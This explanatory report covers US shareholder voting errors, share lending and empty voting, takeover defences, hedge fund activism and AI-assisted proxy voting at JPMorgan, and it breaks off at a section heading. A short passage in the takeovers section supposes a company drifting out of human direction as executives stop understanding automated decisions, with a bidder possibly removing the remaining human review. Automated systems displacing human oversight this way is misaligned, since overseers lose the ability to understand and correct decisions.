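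T. Rowe's software filled in each ballot according to the firm's standard policy of supporting any merger that management supported. In July a governance specialist changed the Dell vote to "against". Dell postponed the meeting three times, and each time the specialist checked that the instruction was still in place. Then, in early September, ISS's platform created a new record for the rescheduled meeting, which replaced the old record and deleted the "against" instruction. T. Rowe's software filled in "for" again, and nobody on its voting team checked. ISS passed the "for" vote to Broadridge, which voted the shares for the merger.

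The mistake did not change the result. Without those 31 million votes, the merger would still have had the support of about 56% of all Dell shares. But it cost T. Rowe's clients their appraisal rights. In May 2016 Laster ruled that they could not seek a fair price for shares that Cede had voted in favour. Later that month the court found that the buyout had undervalued Dell by $6 billion, according to Fortune (2016). T. Rowe paid its clients about $194 million in compensation, as ThinkAdvisor's *T. Rowe Price to Pay $194M Over Botched Dell Proxy Vote* (2016) reported. (Delaware's supreme court threw out the $6 billion valuation in 2017, too late for T. Rowe.)

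Nobody at T. Rowe noticed the mistake for almost a year. It came out because mutual funds must publish their votes, and in August 2014 the funds' filings showed they had supported a deal their manager had attacked. T. Rowe asked Broadridge what had happened and learned that the request had to come from State Street, the custodian bank that was Broadridge's client. State Street obtained the records within a week.

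Broadridge could tell how the shares had been voted because it gives each position a control number. In earlier Delaware cases, both sides had agreed that nobody could show how Cede had voted particular shares. The information needed to confirm a vote therefore existed in the Dell case, but nobody put it together until there was a dispute over a great deal of money.

### More votes than shares

Suppose a broker's clients own 1,000 shares in a company. They have paid in full for 700 and bought the other 300 "on margin", partly with money borrowed from the broker. Brokers may lend out margin shares, and this one has lent 200. The borrower sold them to another broker's client, who also expects to vote them.

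The first broker now has 800 shares at DTC, but its clients' accounts still show 1,000. If it asks every client to vote and all of them do, it collects 1,000 votes. The new investor's 200 votes bring the total to 1,200 votes on 1,000 shares, which is called over-voting.

Tabulators do not simply count the extra votes. According to the SEC, some accept a broker's votes in the order they arrive and stop at the limit, here 800. Others reject all of the broker's votes if the total is too high. Most brokers therefore reconcile the numbers first, in one of three ways:

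| When the broker reconciles | Votes sent if every client votes | Votes sent if 30% of each group votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before it sends out voting forms | 800 | 240 |
| After the forms come back | 800 | 300 |
| Hybrid: margin clients say first whether they want to vote | 800 | 300 |

A broker that reconciles in advance typically gives the fully paid clients all 700 of their votes and divides the remaining 100 among the margin clients. Every vote a client then casts will count, but some votes go to people who won't use them. With 30% turnout, clients with 300 shares want to vote and the broker has 800 votes available, but it submits only 240.

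A broker that waits for its clients to vote has to cut 200 votes only if they all do, and it might take them from the margin clients. If the broker owns shares in the company, it can give up its own votes instead. Brokers told the SEC that only 20% to 30% of their retail clients usually vote, so brokers with mostly retail clients rarely run short. Clients may not know which method their broker uses, and margin clients may never find out that the broker cut their votes.

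Over-voting can also happen when a seller fails to deliver shares on time and the buyer's broker credits the buyer's account anyway. Such failures fell by almost 90% after the SEC tightened its rules in 2008.

There is little good evidence on how much over-voting reaches the final count. A 2005 study by the Securities Transfer Association, a trade group for the firms that keep companies' share registers, found over-voting at all 341 companies it examined, according to slides on corporate elections by the finance professor David Yermack. Yermack also gives a consensus estimate that corporate elections are accurate to within about 5% either way. These figures are old, and by 2010 the brokers' processing firms had software that warned brokers before they submitted too many votes. That year the SEC said it lacked data on whether over-voting or under-voting was occurring, and asked for evidence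 that either had ever decided a result.

### A count that changed twice

In a proxy contest, a challenger asks shareholders to replace a company's directors with its own candidates. An error of a few percent can change the result of a close contest, but not of an election where a director wins with 95% of the vote.

In 2017 Nelson Peltz, whose firm Trian owned $3.5 billion of Procter & Gamble stock, ran for the board seat held by Ernesto Zedillo. P&G announced at its October meeting that Peltz had lost. Its preliminary count put him behind by 973.0 million votes to 979.2 million, according to Reuters' *Procter & Gamble says Peltz loses board seat bid* (2017). *Post Vote Update* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, put the gap at about 0.2% of all P&G shares.

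P&G's figure was partly guesswork because shareholders returned blue cards to the company or white cards to Trian, and neither side knew the other's total. According to WCPO's *Nelson Peltz claims victory*, P&G based the figure on its own blue cards, the number of shares outstanding and what it knew about shareholders who weren't voting.

In November the independent inspector, IVS Associates, finished counting both sets of votes and had Peltz ahead by about 42,780 shares. *P&G Stock Rises on Proxy Vote Recount* (Armental, 2017) puts that at 0.0016% of the shares outstanding. Fox Business' *P&G Says Still Reviewing Razor-Thin Proxy Vote* reports that the two sides could then dispute questionable votes in front of IVS. Zedillo came out ahead after a recount of nearly two billion votes, many of them on paper.

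P&G gave Peltz a seat anyway. It enlarged the board from 11 to 13 and said it did so partly because the result was so close, according to Reuters' *P&G Appoints Activist Investor Nelson Peltz to Board Following Proxy Battle* (2017). This was sensible, since nobody could tell from the count with much confidence which man the shareholders preferred. The two sides had spent an estimated $100 million or more on the campaign, so both had good reason to examine doubtful ballots. Nobody is likely to check the count so carefully when an unopposed director gets 50.5%.

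### Why a lender loses the vote

Funds lend shares to earn income. Many borrowers are short sellers, who sell the borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. Whoever buys the shares gets all the rights that come with them, including the vote, so the fund loses its vote. To vote, the fund must end the loan and get the shares back by the record date. If it lends the shares after that date, it can still vote.

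Funds may not learn in time that a vote is worth recalling lent shares for, because companies typically send out the ballot after the record date. The New York Stock Exchange requires companies to give it at least ten days' notice of the record date and agenda, but in 2010 it did not pass that notice on to the public. The SEC considered making companies publish the agenda early, but recognised that boards are often still deciding what to put on it. SEC staff have said since 1972 that a fund's directors should recall lent shares if the fund's managers know that a material event is coming.

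Some institutions do recall lent shares. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess (2015) used daily lending data from 2007 to 2009 and found that the supply of shares for lending shrank before record dates as institutions held shares back or recalled them, more so at companies with poor performance or weak governance. Management got less support in the vote where recalls were higher. This suggests that some institutions value their votes enough to give up lending income for them, though a controversial ballot could cause both the recalls and the opposition.

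The largest index fund managers are more selective about recalling lent shares to vote. Under its published policy, BlackRock compares the income from a loan with the economic value of the vote, and it has concluded that most votes are worth less. Vanguard and State Street have also decided recalls case by case. This is reasonable for routine items such as approving an auditor, where a recall would cost savers money without changing the result.

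In a contested election, by contrast, recalling lent shares can be worth far more than it costs. Suppose a fund with a $500 million stake has lent a tenth of it for a fee of 0.3% a year. Recalling those shares for two weeks costs the fund about $5,800 in lost fees. If a challenger's victory would raise the share price by 10%, and there is a one in 200 chance that the lent shares will decide the result, the recall is worth $250,000 to the fund on average.

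The fund manager might still prefer to leave the shares on loan. At the Vanguard trust's fee of 0.0105% a year, the manager would earn only about $26 a year from that $250,000 gain. Even if the gain lasted indefinitely, those fees would be worth about $260 today, discounted at 10% a year. Some managers also keep part of the lending income. A manager that kept a fifth would give up about $1,150 by recalling the shares, which is more than it would earn in extra fees, even though the recall would be best for its investors.

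Since 2024 funds have had to disclose how many shares they voted and how many they lent and did not recall. Before then, a fund that had lent 99% of its shares in a company could report how it voted without mentioning that it had voted only the remaining 1%.

### Voting without owning the risk

Share lending can separate a vote from the gains and losses on the share, so someone can collect votes without taking on the risk. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black named this "empty voting" in 2006. An empty voter has more votes than its economic interest in the company justifies, and sometimes profits when the company loses value.

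In their best-known example, the drug company Mylan agreed in 2004 to buy another, King Pharmaceuticals, for well above its market value. The hedge fund Perry owned about seven million King shares and wanted the deal to go through. Mylan's shareholders had to approve the purchase, so Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan, which made it one of the company's largest voters. It also used contracts with banks to remove nearly all its exposure to Mylan's share price. Perry then had a reason to want Mylan to overpay, because each extra dollar Mylan paid for a King share was worth about $7 million to Perry, while a fall in Mylan's price would cost it almost nothing.

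The companies dropped the merger in 2005 before Perry could vote. In 2009 Perry paid $150,000 to settle SEC charges that it had not disclosed its stake properly. Perry might have been free to vote the shares if it had filed the right form on time.

Borrowing shares over the record date is a simpler way to get votes. Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues (2007), in *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, looked for signs of this in the American share-lending market. Their data covered more than 6,000 record dates from November 1998 to October 1999, according to a 2006 Econophysics blog post, *Vote Buying & Financial Engineering*. Borrowing jumped on the record date and fell almost as much the next day, according to *One Borrowed Share, But One Very Real Vote* (2006). The researchers thought the only plausible explanation was that traders had borrowed shares to get the votes.

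On average, borrowers paid nothing extra for a vote. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that lenders may give votes away because they don't know how to use them. For example, a fund might not know whether a merger is a good one, while another investor with a large stake has studied the deal. Both gain if the better side wins, so the fund may do better to let that investor use its votes than to guess. In that case, vote trading would give informed investors more votes.

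Some of the evidence fits this account. Borrowing rose more at companies that had performed badly, especially when the vote was close, and it was associated with support for shareholder proposals and opposition to management. Results in Britain were similar. But a lender usually doesn't know why someone wants its shares. An investor in Perry's position could have borrowed votes just as cheaply, and would also have been most interested in close votes. The study shows that an active market for votes existed in the late 1990s, but its voting data can't establish how many borrowers wanted the company to do well.

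A milder form of the same separation exists throughout the system. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026), a law review article, argues that voting and financial rights are now routinely separated, so the people with the most voting power often have little incentive to use it. Index fund managers fit this description, but their position is very different from Perry's. A manager usually gains when its investors do, if only slightly, and it owes them a fiduciary duty.

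### What has changed by 2026

Kahan and Rock (2008), in *The Hanging Chads of Corporate Voting*, trace the system's failures to three causes: its complexity, the way investors hold shares, and voters whose interests differ from those of other shareholders. They conclude that voting will remain "noisy, imprecise and disturbingly opaque" unless the way Americans own shares changes fundamentally. In *On Improving Shareholder Voting* (2009), they go further and argue that shareholder voting is a weak way to hold managers to account and should not carry much weight.

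Their pessimism is most justified for close contests. Most votes are too lopsided for counting errors to change the result, and the more common problem with those votes is that investors have not thought about them.

Companies could confirm votes without the fundamental change that Kahan and Rock have in mind. In 2010 the SEC suggested giving each investor an anonymous code that would follow the vote from Broadridge to the tabulator, so the company could confirm it had counted the vote without learning who cast it. In October 2025 the Council of Institutional Investors was still asking the SEC for this kind of end-to-end confirmation, according to Grogan-Fenn (2025). The EU's Shareholder Rights Directive already entitles shareholders to ask after a meeting for confirmation that the company recorded and counted their votes.

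T. Rowe might have caught its mistake before the Dell meeting if it had received confirmation that its shares were recorded as voting "for". If the confirmation had arrived after the meeting, the firm would only have learned sooner what it had lost. Confirmation would not address empty voting, because Perry's votes would have matched its instructions.

Tokenised shares, which are digital tokens on a blockchain that represent shares, could change the ownership chain. If a company issued tokens directly to investors, its register could in principle show who owned each one, without a pool or Cede in between. Many current products instead add a layer to the chain. With Dinari's dShares, a custodian holds ordinary shares and investors hold tokens linked to them. Since November 2026, eligible holders have been able to vote through Broadridge, which counts their votes alongside those of other shareholders,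 according to Asset Servicing Times' *Dinari integrates Broadridge's proxy voting services into dShares*.

The New York Stock Exchange also plans to use Broadridge's software for tokenised shares, linking each investor's digital wallet to its votes, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Broadridge to bring onchain shareholder services to NYSE*. That could make over-voting much rarer, because the system would show which wallet held each token on the record date. But an investor could still borrow tokens for a day, or buy them and hedge away the risk.

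Broadridge has strengthened its position by buying Proxymity, a digital voting platform that connects companies, banks and investors in more than 105 markets. It announced the purchase on December 1, 2026 (Broadridge, 2026). According to Asset Servicing Times' *Broadridge acquires Proxymity*, the firms say customers will get meeting information sooner and see more of what happens along the chain of custodians. A company that handles more of the chain could more easily follow a vote from end to end. However, Global Custodian's *Broadridge acquires Proxymity in landmark deal for digital proxy voting* calls Proxymity Broadridge's biggest challenger, so banks and investors who are unhappy with Broadridge now have one fewer alternative.

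## Takeovers and activist campaigns as a check on management

Shareholders rarely vote out the managers of a badly run company, but a buyer can replace them. In theory, the market for corporate control therefore protects savers even when nobody studies the ballots for their shares, but boards have strong defences against unwanted buyers. Much of the pressure on managers now comes from activist hedge funds, which buy a small stake, campaign for change and need other shareholders' votes to get it.

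### Manne's argument and its weak points

In 1965, when economists thought of mergers mainly as a threat to competition, the law professor Henry Manne argued that many mergers happen because control of a company is valuable to anyone who can run it better (McChesney 1999, *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*). Small shareholders benefit without doing anything, and Manne thought the greatest benefits probably went to those least aware of the process.

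The argument assumes that bad management lowers the share price, but prices also fall for reasons that managers can't control. Chandler (2011), the Delaware judge in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, reports that shares in Airgas, an American distributor of industrial gases, traded mostly in the $40s and $50s in 2007 and 2008. They dropped to $27 in March 2009, during the financial crisis, and soon recovered to the mid-$40s. The quality of Airgas's management is unlikely to have changed enough within a few months to explain the fall and recovery.

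Manne's next premise is that a low share price attracts buyers who expect to run the company better. The further the price falls below what good managers could achieve, the more a buyer stands to gain. But a low price can also put a well-run company at risk of takeover, because buyers can have other reasons to want it. Airgas generally met or beat its own plans, but Air Products, a larger gas company, hoped to gain from combining the two businesses. Air Products considered buying Airgas in 2007 and found it too expensive, then returned in 2009, after the recession had made the shares cheaper.

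Finally, the buyer replaces the managers and the company improves. McChesney points out that Manne never specified how. A buyer may also run the company badly or pay too much for it. Air Products' own shares fell by roughly 10% to 15% when it announced its bid, a drop its finance chief blamed on uncertainty about the deal. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of research on mergers, concludes that the evidence suggests the market for corporate control produces "no meaningful benefits at all". But such research can easily miss improvements at companies that nobody buys, where managers may work harder because they fear a bid.

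### Why shareholders may refuse a good offer

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed why a company's shareholders may not sell at a price that leaves a buyer a profit, even if the buyer could improve the company.

Suppose a badly run company's shares are worth $80 each. A bidder who could make them worth $100 offers $90 a share, on condition that most shareholders accept. If the bid succeeds, the sellers and the bidder each gain $10 a share.

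An investor with 100 shares has too few to affect the result. If the bid succeeds, she gets $9,000 by selling but has shares worth $10,000 if she refuses. If it fails, the offer lapses and she has shares worth $8,000 either way. She can only lose by accepting, and so can every other small shareholder, so they all refuse and the shares stay at $80. The bidder would have to offer the full $100, which means it would make no profit on the shares and would still owe large fees to lawyers and bankers.

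A bidder can partly solve this problem by buying some shares before announcing the bid. If it quietly buys five million at $80, it makes $100 million on them even if it pays $100 for the rest. But if making the bid costs $150 million, the bidder still loses $50 million, even though the takeover would raise the company's value by $2 billion.

Grossman and Hart suggested that a company's charter could let a successful bidder keep some of the improvement in the company's value. If the bidder could take $12 of the $20 gain on each remaining share, a shareholder who refused the $90 offer would end up with only $88. A later merger can have a similar effect by forcing the remaining shareholders to sell. Chandler thought that Airgas shareholders who turned down Air Products' offer would probably have received the same price in a later merger, so they had little to gain by waiting.

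The problem is also less severe when nobody knows whether a bid will succeed. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* shows that such a bid can succeed at a price below the full improved value of the shares. In the example, suppose the bidder promises to buy any shares offered to it, whatever the other shareholders do, and has a 50% chance of winning control. A share that an investor keeps will be worth $100 if the bid succeeds and $80 if it fails, which averages $90, so she has no reason to refuse an offer of $90.

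Large shareholders make a bid easier still. An index fund manager with 9% of the company might realise that the bid will fail without its shares, so its choice is between $90 and $80. Since a few managers now hold large blocks of most big American companies, free riding is probably a smaller obstacle than it was when Grossman and Hart wrote. In the Airgas case, both sides expected most shareholders to accept the offer, but the board blocked it.

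### How a poison pill works

A poison pill, formally a shareholder rights plan, penalizes anyone who buys more than a set share of a company without the board's approval. The Delaware judge McCormick traces its popularity to the 1980s, when bidders often made two-tier offers. A bidder might offer $90 a share for the first half of the stock and say it would later pay $70 a share for the rest. Shareholders would hurry to sell for fear of getting only $70, even if they all thought their shares were worth more than $90.

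Household International, an American conglomerate, adopted an early poison pill in August 1984. Its directors approved the plan by 14 votes to two, although nobody had made a bid. If a buyer acquired 20% of Household and later merged with it, Household's other shareholders could buy $200 of the buyer's stock for $100. John Moran, one of the directors, sued. His own firm was Household's largest shareholder and had discussed buying the company. The SEC supported his challenge, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the pill in *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985).

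Poison pills now usually let the target's other shareholders buy its own stock at a discount. According to the Cato Institute (2007), a typical plan takes effect when a bidder owns 10% to 15% of the company, and lets every other shareholder buy two shares for the price of one. Suppose a bidder buys 15 million of a company's 100 million shares at $80 each. For each share they hold, the other shareholders can then buy two new ones for a total of $80. If they all do, the company has 270 million shares worth about $55 each. The bidder's stake falls from 15% to 5.6%, and the bidder loses about $380 million, nearly a third of what it paid.

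A bidder would not knowingly accept this loss. *Defusing the Nuclear Weapon of Corporate Governance* (2022) describes the threat of dilution as a way to force the bidder to negotiate with the board. The board can cancel the pill if it likes the offer. If the board refuses, the bidder has to persuade shareholders to elect directors who will cancel it.

A staggered board, also called a classified board, slows a bidder's attempt to win control of the board. With a third of the seats up for election each year, the bidder usually has to win at two annual meetings to gain a majority.

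### Air Products' bid for Airgas

Airgas had both defences. Air Products privately offered $60 a share in October 2009, made a public bid in February 2010 and had raised its offer to $70 by December. Airgas's directors said the company was worth at least $78 a share in a sale. Its pill would take effect if Air Products reached a 15% stake.

In September 2010, Airgas shareholders elected three Air Products candidates to the company's nine-member board. Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive, lost his seat, but eight days later the board created a tenth seat and gave it to him. The new directors asked for their own lawyer and another financial adviser, and studied the company's figures. They agreed with their colleagues that $70 a share was too low, and one told the board that it had to protect the poison pill.

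Air Products asked the court to remove the defences. Under Delaware law, a board must show that it reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded in proportion. Chandler doubted that any threat remained, since the shareholders were sophisticated investors who had had over a year to consider the offer. But the state's supreme court had already decided that a low price can count as a threat, because shareholders might mistakenly accept it. By the time of this case, about 46% of the shares belonged to arbitrageurs and similar investors, many of whom had bought for less than $70 and wanted a quick profit.

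A defence is also out of proportion if it makes winning control "realistically unattainable". Chandler ruled that Air Products could still win three more seats at the next annual meeting, about eight months away. Airgas's own expert testified that no bidder had ever taken over a staggered board by winning two annual elections in a row.

Shareholders could also remove the entire board at a special meeting, but only with the votes of 67% of all outstanding shares. Air Products owned 2%, Airgas's insiders owned 11%, and another 12% had not voted in September. If the insiders opposed removal and the same 12% again did not vote, Air Products would have needed about 87% of the remaining shares. Neither side's expert could name a contested election won by such a large margin.

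Airgas's directors had a reasonable case on the price. Air Products' candidates could have supported its offer but rejected it after seeing the figures, which is better evidence than the opinion of directors defending their own jobs. The defences also gave Airgas time to push the offer up by $10. But Chandler cited research showing that boards tend to overvalue their companies, and said he did not share the directors' confidence in their analysis.

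Under the ruling, a board can reject a bid only if it can convince a court that it acted in good faith and investigated properly. It can then hold out until it loses enough elections. A hostile takeover in Delaware therefore depends on shareholder votes, the check that takeovers were supposed to replace. In Britain, by contrast, managers need shareholders' consent before they can obstruct a bid, according to the Cato Institute.

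### What takeover defences cost shareholders

Critics say staggered boards protect poor managers. Supporters say they help directors bargain for a higher price and pursue long-term projects that outsiders find hard to value. Researchers have found evidence for each side.

Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that companies with staggered boards were worth less. Cremers, Litov and Sepe followed companies from 1978 to 2015 and found the opposite (*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016).

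Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon, in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, tested both results on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. The negative effect disappeared once they accounted for other features of the companies, including other protections for managers. The positive effect came from a method that assumes each company's hidden characteristics stay the same, which is unlikely over more than two decades. It also disappeared when they split the period in two. They concluded that staggered boards have no significant effect on average, though they may help some companies and harm others. Cremers, Sepe and Masconale dispute that conclusion in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?*.

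The Airgas dispute also provided a natural experiment. In 2010 a lower court ruling would have let Air Products contest a second set of board seats in January 2011, four months after the first. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed it several weeks later. If investors thought staggered boards were harmful, shares in companies with them should have risen after the first ruling and fallen after the reversal. Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?*, found evidence that investors did see them as harmful.

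But Amihud and Stoyanov (2017), in *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?*, found that the result was no longer statistically significant when they excluded a few penny stocks or companies worth less than $10 million. Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, replied that the result held in a wide range of other tests. Even if Cohen and Wang are right, evidence this sensitive to tiny companies is a poor guide to large ones.

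A company's age may explain some of the conflict. Guernsey, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Thirty Years of Change* that in the 1990s and 2000s, staggered boards were associated with higher value at newly public companies and lower value at older ones. The pattern disappeared in the 2010s, when companies became more likely to drop staggered boards as they aged. This is consistent with companies dropping the defence once it stopped being useful, though the researchers caution that they can't establish what caused the trends.

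Staggered boards have become rare at the largest companies but not elsewhere. The share of S&P 500 companies with one fell from 60% in the early 1990s to 12% in 2020. Among companies outside the S&P 1500, the share rose from 42% to 52%. A bidder for most S&P 500 companies therefore needs to win only one board election to remove a poison pill.

### How activist hedge funds make money

Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy investors. *Governance by Persuasion* (Brav, Jiang and Li, 2021) defines an activist hedge fund as one that buys a minority stake in a company and then presses its managers for changes that might raise the share price. The fund might ask the company to return cash to shareholders, sell a division or replace the chief executive.

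Activists have a much stronger incentive than index fund managers do. Suppose a hedge fund buys six million shares of the company in the earlier example at $80 each, and its campaign raises the price to $100. The fund gains $120 million, and a manager who keeps 20% of the profits earns $24 million. An index fund manager with the same stake would earn an extra $12,600 a year at the Vanguard trust's fee.

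Other shareholders still free ride, and receive $1.88 billion of the $2 billion gain. *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids* (Burkart and Lee, 2015) compares this with a takeover. A bidder has to pay shareholders for the improvement in advance. An activist doesn't have to buy them out, but it keeps only a small part of the gain, so it has little reason to attempt an expensive overhaul of a company. It can still press the company to sell itself to a bidder who will, and Burkart and Lee think activists can make takeovers more common this way.

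An activist that can't persuade a company's managers can run a proxy contest, but it needs other shareholders' votes to win. Suppose it has 6% of the votes cast and the three big index fund managers have 29%, their estimated share at the median S&P 500 company. The activist then needs more than two thirds of the remaining votes if all three oppose it, but less than a quarter if all three support it. The weight of these votes explains how Engine No. 1 could win seats at Exxon and why index fund managers' tendency to side with boards matters so much to activists.

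### Whether activism improves companies

*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) examines American hedge fund campaigns from 2001 to 2006. Share prices rose by about 7% more than expected around the announcement of a campaign, and did not fall back over the following year. Activists got at least part of what they wanted in two thirds of cases. They seldom sought control, and most were not confrontational. Afterwards, the targeted companies paid more to shareholders, performed better and replaced their chief executives more often.

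In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) followed companies for five years after an activist campaign. They found no support for some critics' claim that activists raise the share price now at the expense of the company's future.

It is easier to show that activists did no lasting harm than to show that they did lasting good. Activists often choose companies that have had a bad spell, and some of those would have recovered anyway. When a company's profit margin falls from 10% to 6% and returns to 9% after an activist arrives, the recovery is weaker evidence that the campaign worked if a similar company with no activist had the same fall and recovery. *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (deHaan, Larcker and McClure, 2018) made this kind of comparison and found no unusual improvement in operating performance, and long-term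 share returns that were not significantly different from zero.

The 7% rise is therefore good evidence that investors welcome activists. It is weaker evidence that activists improve how companies operate, because some investors may only be hoping for a takeover.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a campaign. Allaire and Dauphin (2015) point to one study that counted 988 target companies from 1994 to 2007 and another that counted 2,626 from 1994 to 2008. One extra year can't explain a difference that large. Average returns may depend heavily on which campaigns a researcher includes.

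### Fewer campaigns, but not fewer contests

Before September 2022, a shareholder who voted by proxy in a contested board election like Procter & Gamble's had to use one side's card and generally couldn't combine candidates from both. An SEC rule now requires a universal proxy card, which lists both sides' candidates. Shareholders can now vote to replace one weak director and keep the rest, so an activist no longer has to convince an index fund manager that its whole list is better.

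Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted activist campaigns at Russell 3000 companies in the first half of each year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All campaigns | 376 | 254 | 95 |
| Campaigns at S&P 500 companies | 296 | 171 | 48 |
| Proxy contests | 26 | 46 | 36 |
| Contests seeking some seats but not control | 62% | 78% | 89% |

The total number of campaigns fell by nearly 75% from its 2024 peak, but this is a poor measure of the threat to managers. In 2024, 93% of the campaigns were exempt solicitations, in which a shareholder publicly urges others to vote a certain way without collecting their proxies. These fell from about 350 to about 58, which accounts for the entire decline. In January 2026, SEC staff said they would object to voluntary notices of such solicitations from shareholders with less than $5 million of stock. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore think the general decline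 in activism mattered more than this guidance, but exempt solicitations made up nearly all of that activism.

Proxy contests, which can remove directors, were more common in 2026 than in 2024, and a growing share seek only some board seats. The universal proxy card would be expected to encourage such contests, but it can't easily explain the growth because it was already in use in all three years. Activists may have learned what shareholders will support. Both voting experts in the Airgas case agreed that investors are generally more willing to elect a few new directors than to hand over control.

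### Why size protects a company

Only two of the 36 contests in 2026 were at S&P 500 companies, down from 13 in 2025. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, but takeovers clearly become harder as a company grows. Air Products' final offer valued Airgas at about $5.9 billion. NVIDIA was worth about $5.2 trillion in May 2026. A bidder paying a 30% premium would need about $6.8 trillion, so nobody could realistically threaten to buy the company.

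An activist can still make money at a very large company. A $3.5 billion stake, the size of Trian's in Procter & Gamble, gains $350 million if the share price rises by 10%, however large the company is. But that stake would be only 0.07% of NVIDIA, so the activist would have almost no votes of its own. At the largest companies, the threat to managers therefore depends almost entirely on whether index funds and other institutions will support an activist's campaign. Dual-class stock can remove that threat if it gives a founder most of the votes.

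### What a bidder has no reason to fix

Bidders and activists look for companies that could be worth more to their shareholders, so they have much less reason to act when a profitable company harms other people. A bidder who bought the polluting factory described earlier and cleaned it up would lose the £20 million that pollution adds to its profits. If the company had chosen not to pollute, a less scrupulous bidder could buy it and profit by starting to pollute, which would cost other companies £100 million.

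A company's share price reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that investors know about the harm and expect it to cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

A company could also lose human direction without attracting a bidder. Its executives might gradually stop understanding the decisions made in their name while profits keep rising. The share price would probably rise too, making the company more expensive to buy and its directors harder to criticise. A bidder would want to restore human control only if it expected this to raise the company's value. If human review were slow or costly, the bidder might gain more by removing what was left of it.

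## How well AI systems judge corporate ballots

Challengers at the largest companies depend on votes from institutions that spend very little time on each ballot. An AI system can read every filing for much less than a stewardship team costs, and some investors began relying on one for US votes in 2026. Researchers have only started to test whether such systems vote well, and while their headline results are encouraging, some look weaker on closer inspection.

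### What investors have adopted

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset managers announced that they would stop using proxy advisors for votes at US companies. An internal memo called the firm the first major investor to do so, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. Proxy IQ, the firm's own AI platform, took over the advisors' work.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes how the firm made the change in two stages. In the 2025 season, its staff stopped seeing proxy advisors' recommendations. On April 1, 2026, they also stopped using the advisors' research and data on US companies, except where the firm has a conflict of interest or a rule requires it to delegate the vote. The firm now uses AI to assess filings, collect data and summarise research for more than 3,000 annual meetings.

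The firm's workload helps explain the appeal of AI-assisted voting. In 2025, the firm voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide and had 31 stewardship specialists, or about 3,200 proposals per specialist, though portfolio managers and analysts share the work.

IPE reports that Wells Fargo's wealth and investment management division dropped ISS at about the same time and moved to an internal voting system. IPE does not describe the system as AI, and the system may just apply the bank's own rules. Other managers can buy AI research from vendors such as Tumelo, which launched a platform in January. Tumelo's co-founder, Will Goodwin, says research can arrive only days before a meeting, which leaves little time to talk to the company.

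### Which steps people still take

"AI voting" can refer to any of four steps. We can illustrate them with the earlier example of a nominee who sits on seven boards when the policy allows five.

| Step | In the example | At JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the data | Find the seven board seats in company filings | AI assesses filings and collects the data |
| Apply the policy | Compare seven with the limit of five | Written guidelines cover many items, and staff can override them |
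| Recommend a vote | Advise voting against the nominee | Proxy IQ gives recommendations to portfolio managers |
| Cast the vote | Send the instruction | The firm was still developing this part of its platform in April 2026 |

The third row comes from a Wall Street Journal report, as summarised in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). JPMorgan's own stewardship report describes a more modest role for AI. It mentions AI only for research and data, and says stewardship staff and investment professionals work together on votes.

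People play the largest role in votes that the guidelines leave open. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's policy on conflicts of interest, these include votes on executive pay, environmental and social proposals, mergers and contested elections. An administrator decides whether such a vote should go to the portfolio managers. When staff override a guideline, the firm keeps a record, which may include a statement that the vote was free of material conflicts.

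A mistake at one step can make the results of later steps wrong. If the system finds only four of the nominee's seven board seats, it will apply the policy correctly and still recommend the wrong vote. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation would have no reason to question it. The last step also needs checking, since T. Rowe Price lost its "against" vote on Dell after a person had entered it correctly.

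Rob Hardy, who used to run investment stewardship at JPMorgan's asset management business, thinks AI could help with the "boring and routine stuff", but he worries that managers will use it as an excuse to cut their stewardship teams. He suggests that clients ask which votes are automatic, what triggers a human review and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Jane Sadowsky, a company director, says AI "relocates" judgment. Much of it moves to the people who write the guidelines and decide which votes need a second look.

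### What the voting records can show

JPMorgan's published totals are for 2025, when it opposed management on about 10.5% of proposals. That was before it stopped using the advisors' US research, so the figure is a baseline for the new system and doesn't show how well it works. Averages for the whole market don't show this either, because they combine the votes of investors who use AI with those of everyone else.

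Individual funds' annual voting disclosures are more useful. Researchers could compare JPMorgan's votes in 2024, 2025 and 2026 with those of other managers on the same items. The two stages of the change would help them separate the effect of losing the advisors' recommendations from the effect of replacing the advisors' research. But the comparison could show only that JPMorgan voted differently. To call the new votes better, researchers would need a standard for judging them.

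### Three ways to define a good vote

Suppose shareholders ask an oil company to set a target for cutting its emissions, and meeting the target would slightly reduce profits. If a fund's policy is to support emissions reporting but oppose targets, a system that applies the policy accurately will vote against the proposal. A system designed to maximise the company's value will also vote against it, unless it predicts that the target would prevent something more expensive, such as a lawsuit. A saver who would accept a lower return in exchange for lower emissions wants the fund to vote for the target.

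AI systems' votes can be judged by three standards, and each needs its own test. Researchers can measure agreement with a policy by comparing a system's answers with those of experts who apply the same policy. They can estimate a vote's effect on value from share prices. To find out whether a vote reflects savers' wishes, they have to ask savers. A good result on one test is only weak evidence of a good result on the others.

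### Matching ISS's recommendations

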